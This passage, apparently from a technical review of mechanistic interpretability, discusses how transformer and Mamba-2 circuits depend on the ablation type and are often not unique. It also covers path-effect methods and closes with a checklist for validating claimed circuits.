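The same paper shows that which circuit counts as correct can depend on the type of ablation. Its example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a short program instead of trained, that calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection, but counterfactual ablation leaves it unchanged, so the circuit can omit it. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this model because researchers had compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit. All three recovered the counterfactual circuit perfectly.

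### Different circuits with equal scores

Even with the ablation fixed, the circuit may not be unique. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a different team from the one that developed Unpack, looked for several circuits for the same task in GPT-2. They used DiscoGP, the mask-learning search that Wei and colleagues applied to speech encoders, but masked only edges. After finding a first circuit $R$, they ran the search again with an added penalty:

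$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges and $\sigma(l_e)$ is close to 1 when the new mask keeps edge $e$. The penalty pushes the search away from edges it has already used.

For name completion, this gave two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each ranked the right name above the other name in every sentence, and removing either circuit left accuracy near chance. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either, compared with about 46 expected by chance. Eight other language benchmarks gave similar pairs, with overlaps between 5.1% and 11.0%. Over 20 runs on name completion, the circuits had 11 edges in common with the penalty and 20 without it.

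Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid mechanism among many. They also prove that many valid circuits should exist if the effects of edges are roughly additive. Twenty edges have about a million subsets, so in a model with tens of thousands of edges, many different subsets will have nearly the same total effect.

The experiment shows that many circuits can do the task, but it is weaker evidence that the intact model uses them all. The search trains a mask, and Wei and colleagues' results with random encoders show how much a trained mask can achieve by itself. Accuracy also measures only which of two names ranks higher, so two circuits with perfect accuracy could have very different logits.

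The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found has three edges, which run from the input tokens to the MLP in layer 0, then to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. With every other edge set to zero, the circuit gives the right answer 86.7% of the time. But the head's queries and keys then receive nothing from the prompt, so it should attend equally to every token. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues originally traced in GPT-2, this head lowers the logit of whichever name it attends to. Equal attention would therefore lower "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary", which appears once, so the three edges probably work by counting names. In the intact model, the same head mainly attends to "Mary" and so lowers the logit of the right answer.

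### Different circuits, possibly one mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer a different interpretation in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which is that circuits with different parts may compute the same thing. They gave a copying task to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and has to produce the sixth.

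The task stayed the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers drew three samples for each of these five conditions and extracted 75 circuits using ACDC, a search that removes edges one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the output too much.

They then tested whether edges found in only one condition, such as rare words, help specifically with that condition. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges unique to one. The table uses the same measure of overlap as before, and the gains are in accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

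| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands | Gain from random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.014 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.028 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 0.024 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.027 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.010 |

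Edges added for one word-frequency band helped on other bands almost as much as on their own. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared only about 39% of their edges, so most of the variation between circuits came from the search rather than from word frequency. Band-specific edges also helped nearly as much on other bands when the task was subject–verb agreement.

These results also make the shrinking intersections in Chen and colleagues' experiment less surprising. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges that appeared in at least three conditions made up at least 99% of the difference in every model above 70 million parameters. An edge drops out of a strict intersection if a single run replaces it with an equivalent one, so a majority vote is a better way to find a stable core.

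To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules. A marker at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy from the text or answer from a memorised table. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, circuits for different rules had an overlap of only 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

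But these two rules require different answers, so the control doesn't show that the tests would distinguish two methods of calculating the same answer. A claim of "one mechanism" would have to rule out a second method. The researchers also swapped internal vectors between bands and found that the output followed the swapped vector at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. However, that figure is for the layer where swapping worked best, which was near the end of most models, and by then the vector may already contain the answer. The evidence supports the claim that the circuits are interchangeable on this task, but not that they all use the same algorithm. It also covers only heads and whole MLP blocks, so individual neurons could still be specialised.

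Differences between circuits sometimes coincide with differences in behaviour. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) compared circuits in Gemma 2 2B for 64 kinds of addition, which varied in the number of digits in each operand. Although addition is commutative, both the edge rankings and the model's accuracy depended on whether the longer number came first or second, and accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points in some cases.

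### Two sets of heads for one effect in Mamba-2

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* tests whether a circuit found in Mamba-2, a state-space model, is unique. Each head in Mamba-2 has a gate that controls how strongly a token writes to the model's memory. The gates open unusually wide at boundaries such as the start of a text or a new line, a pattern the researchers call the state sink.

The researchers selected one set of heads whose gates respond specifically to the start marker, and another set with the highest activations. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the sets shared 13 of 254 heads, about as many as expected by chance. The researchers then silenced each set and measured how much more the prediction loss rose, in nats, than when they silenced the same number of random heads. They repeated the test without the shared heads.

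| Model and predicted tokens | Start-marker heads | Most active heads | Start-marker heads, shared ones excluded | Most active heads, shared ones excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, new lines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, new lines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Both full sets mattered in every case, so finding that one set matters doesn't show that the effect is located only there. The evidence for two separate locations is strongest for new lines in the larger model, where both sets still did more damage than random heads after the researchers excluded the heads they shared. In the other three cases, one of the sets no longer did more damage than random heads.

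The effect also depended on the type of intervention. Silencing the output of the start-marker heads raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, but altering the input to their gates changed it by at most 0.16 nats. The researchers had chosen these heads because of their gates, yet the gates' response to the input accounted for little of the effect.

### Removing one path instead of an edge

Ablating an edge usually disturbs more than one path. Suppose unit $a$ has a value of 2, unit $b$ adds 1 to it, and unit $c$ doubles $b$. The output is $b + c$ = 3 + 6 = 9. If we cut the edge from $a$ to $b$, then $b$ falls to 1, $c$ falls to 2 and the output falls by 6. The path through $c$ accounts for 4 of that fall, and the path straight from $b$ to the output accounts for the other 2.

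Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, a method whose name stands for "isolating path effects", calculate the effect of one path by passing a change along it. With $f$ for what a unit computes and $x$ for everything it reads,

$$\Delta_a = -f_a(x_a), \qquad \Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b), \qquad \Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c)$$

Only the last change reaches the output, and all other paths keep their original values. In the example, the changes are −2, −2 and −4, so the path's effect is 4. When a path's information is replaced instead of removed, the first step uses the difference between $a$'s counterfactual and actual values. The same calculation works for individual neurons.

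However, the effects of single paths may not sum to their combined effect. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u + v - 1)$ with $u = v = 1$, so its activation is 1. Removing the path through either $u$ or $v$ reduces the activation to 0, so each path gets a score of 1, for a total of 2.

The number of paths is another difficulty. Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the output and extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. They assume that no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when strong positive and negative paths cancel, as in the digit-recognition network that Liu and colleagues studied.

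For name completion in GPT-2, the search recovered 97.5% of the known circuit's nodes and 47.6% of its edges. The counterfactual version had a CMD of 0.02 on the benchmark, the same as exact edge patching had. In Qwen2.5, its CMD was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of random circuits. To enter the benchmark, Brunello and colleagues scored each edge by adding up the scores of all the paths through it. Their results therefore don't directly test whether the individual paths are right.

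Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, a third team led by a Chen, separate paths that meet at the same MLP. If $x$ is the input to the layer and $y$ is the output of its attention block, they write

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x + y) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) + \mathrm{MLP}(y) + \text{compensation}$$

For a single ReLU with $x = -1$ and $y = 2$, the left side is 1 and the first two terms on the right are 0 and 2, so the compensation is −1. Removing one of the first two terms leaves the other unchanged. But the skill paths omit the compensation, which contains the interaction between the two inputs, so they may miss computations in which the inputs matter only together.

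The team built circuits in GPT-2 small for ordinary text and for two altered versions that remove the skill being studied, such as copying a repeated pattern. They kept the paths that often appeared for the ordinary text but not for the altered versions. Removing these 325 to 622 paths, depending on the skill, stopped the model from producing its original token in almost all samples. Removing 500 random paths from the same circuit did much less damage. This shows that the skill paths matter as a group, but not that they are enough for the skill. The researchers say the usual faithfulness tests don't apply because the paths deliberately cover only part of the circuit.

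### Checks for a claimed path

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) provides software for many of the checks below. The toolkit treats the coordinates of an MLP's output as its "neurons" by default, so anyone testing a neuron path has to select the hidden units instead.

1. Compare the path with many random paths of the same size and with a path made of the most active units. In Mamba-1, silencing the start-marker channels destroyed the model's ability to retrieve a fact from a long text. Silencing one random set of the same size did no harm, but silencing other channels with strong gates did just as much damage.
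2. Test it on inputs that played no part in finding it, including new names and wordings. Report the spread over individual prompts as well as the average.
3. Intervene in the original model, with attention free to change. A test in a replacement model can confirm only how the replacement works.
4. Use at least two types of ablation and state exactly what each one removes. If the claim concerns particular edges, keep only those edges. In Pythia-1.4B, keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components raised the shared core's accuracy by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.
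5. Repeat the search with different random seeds and samples. If the paths differ, test each one on the others' inputs before concluding that the model uses different mechanisms.
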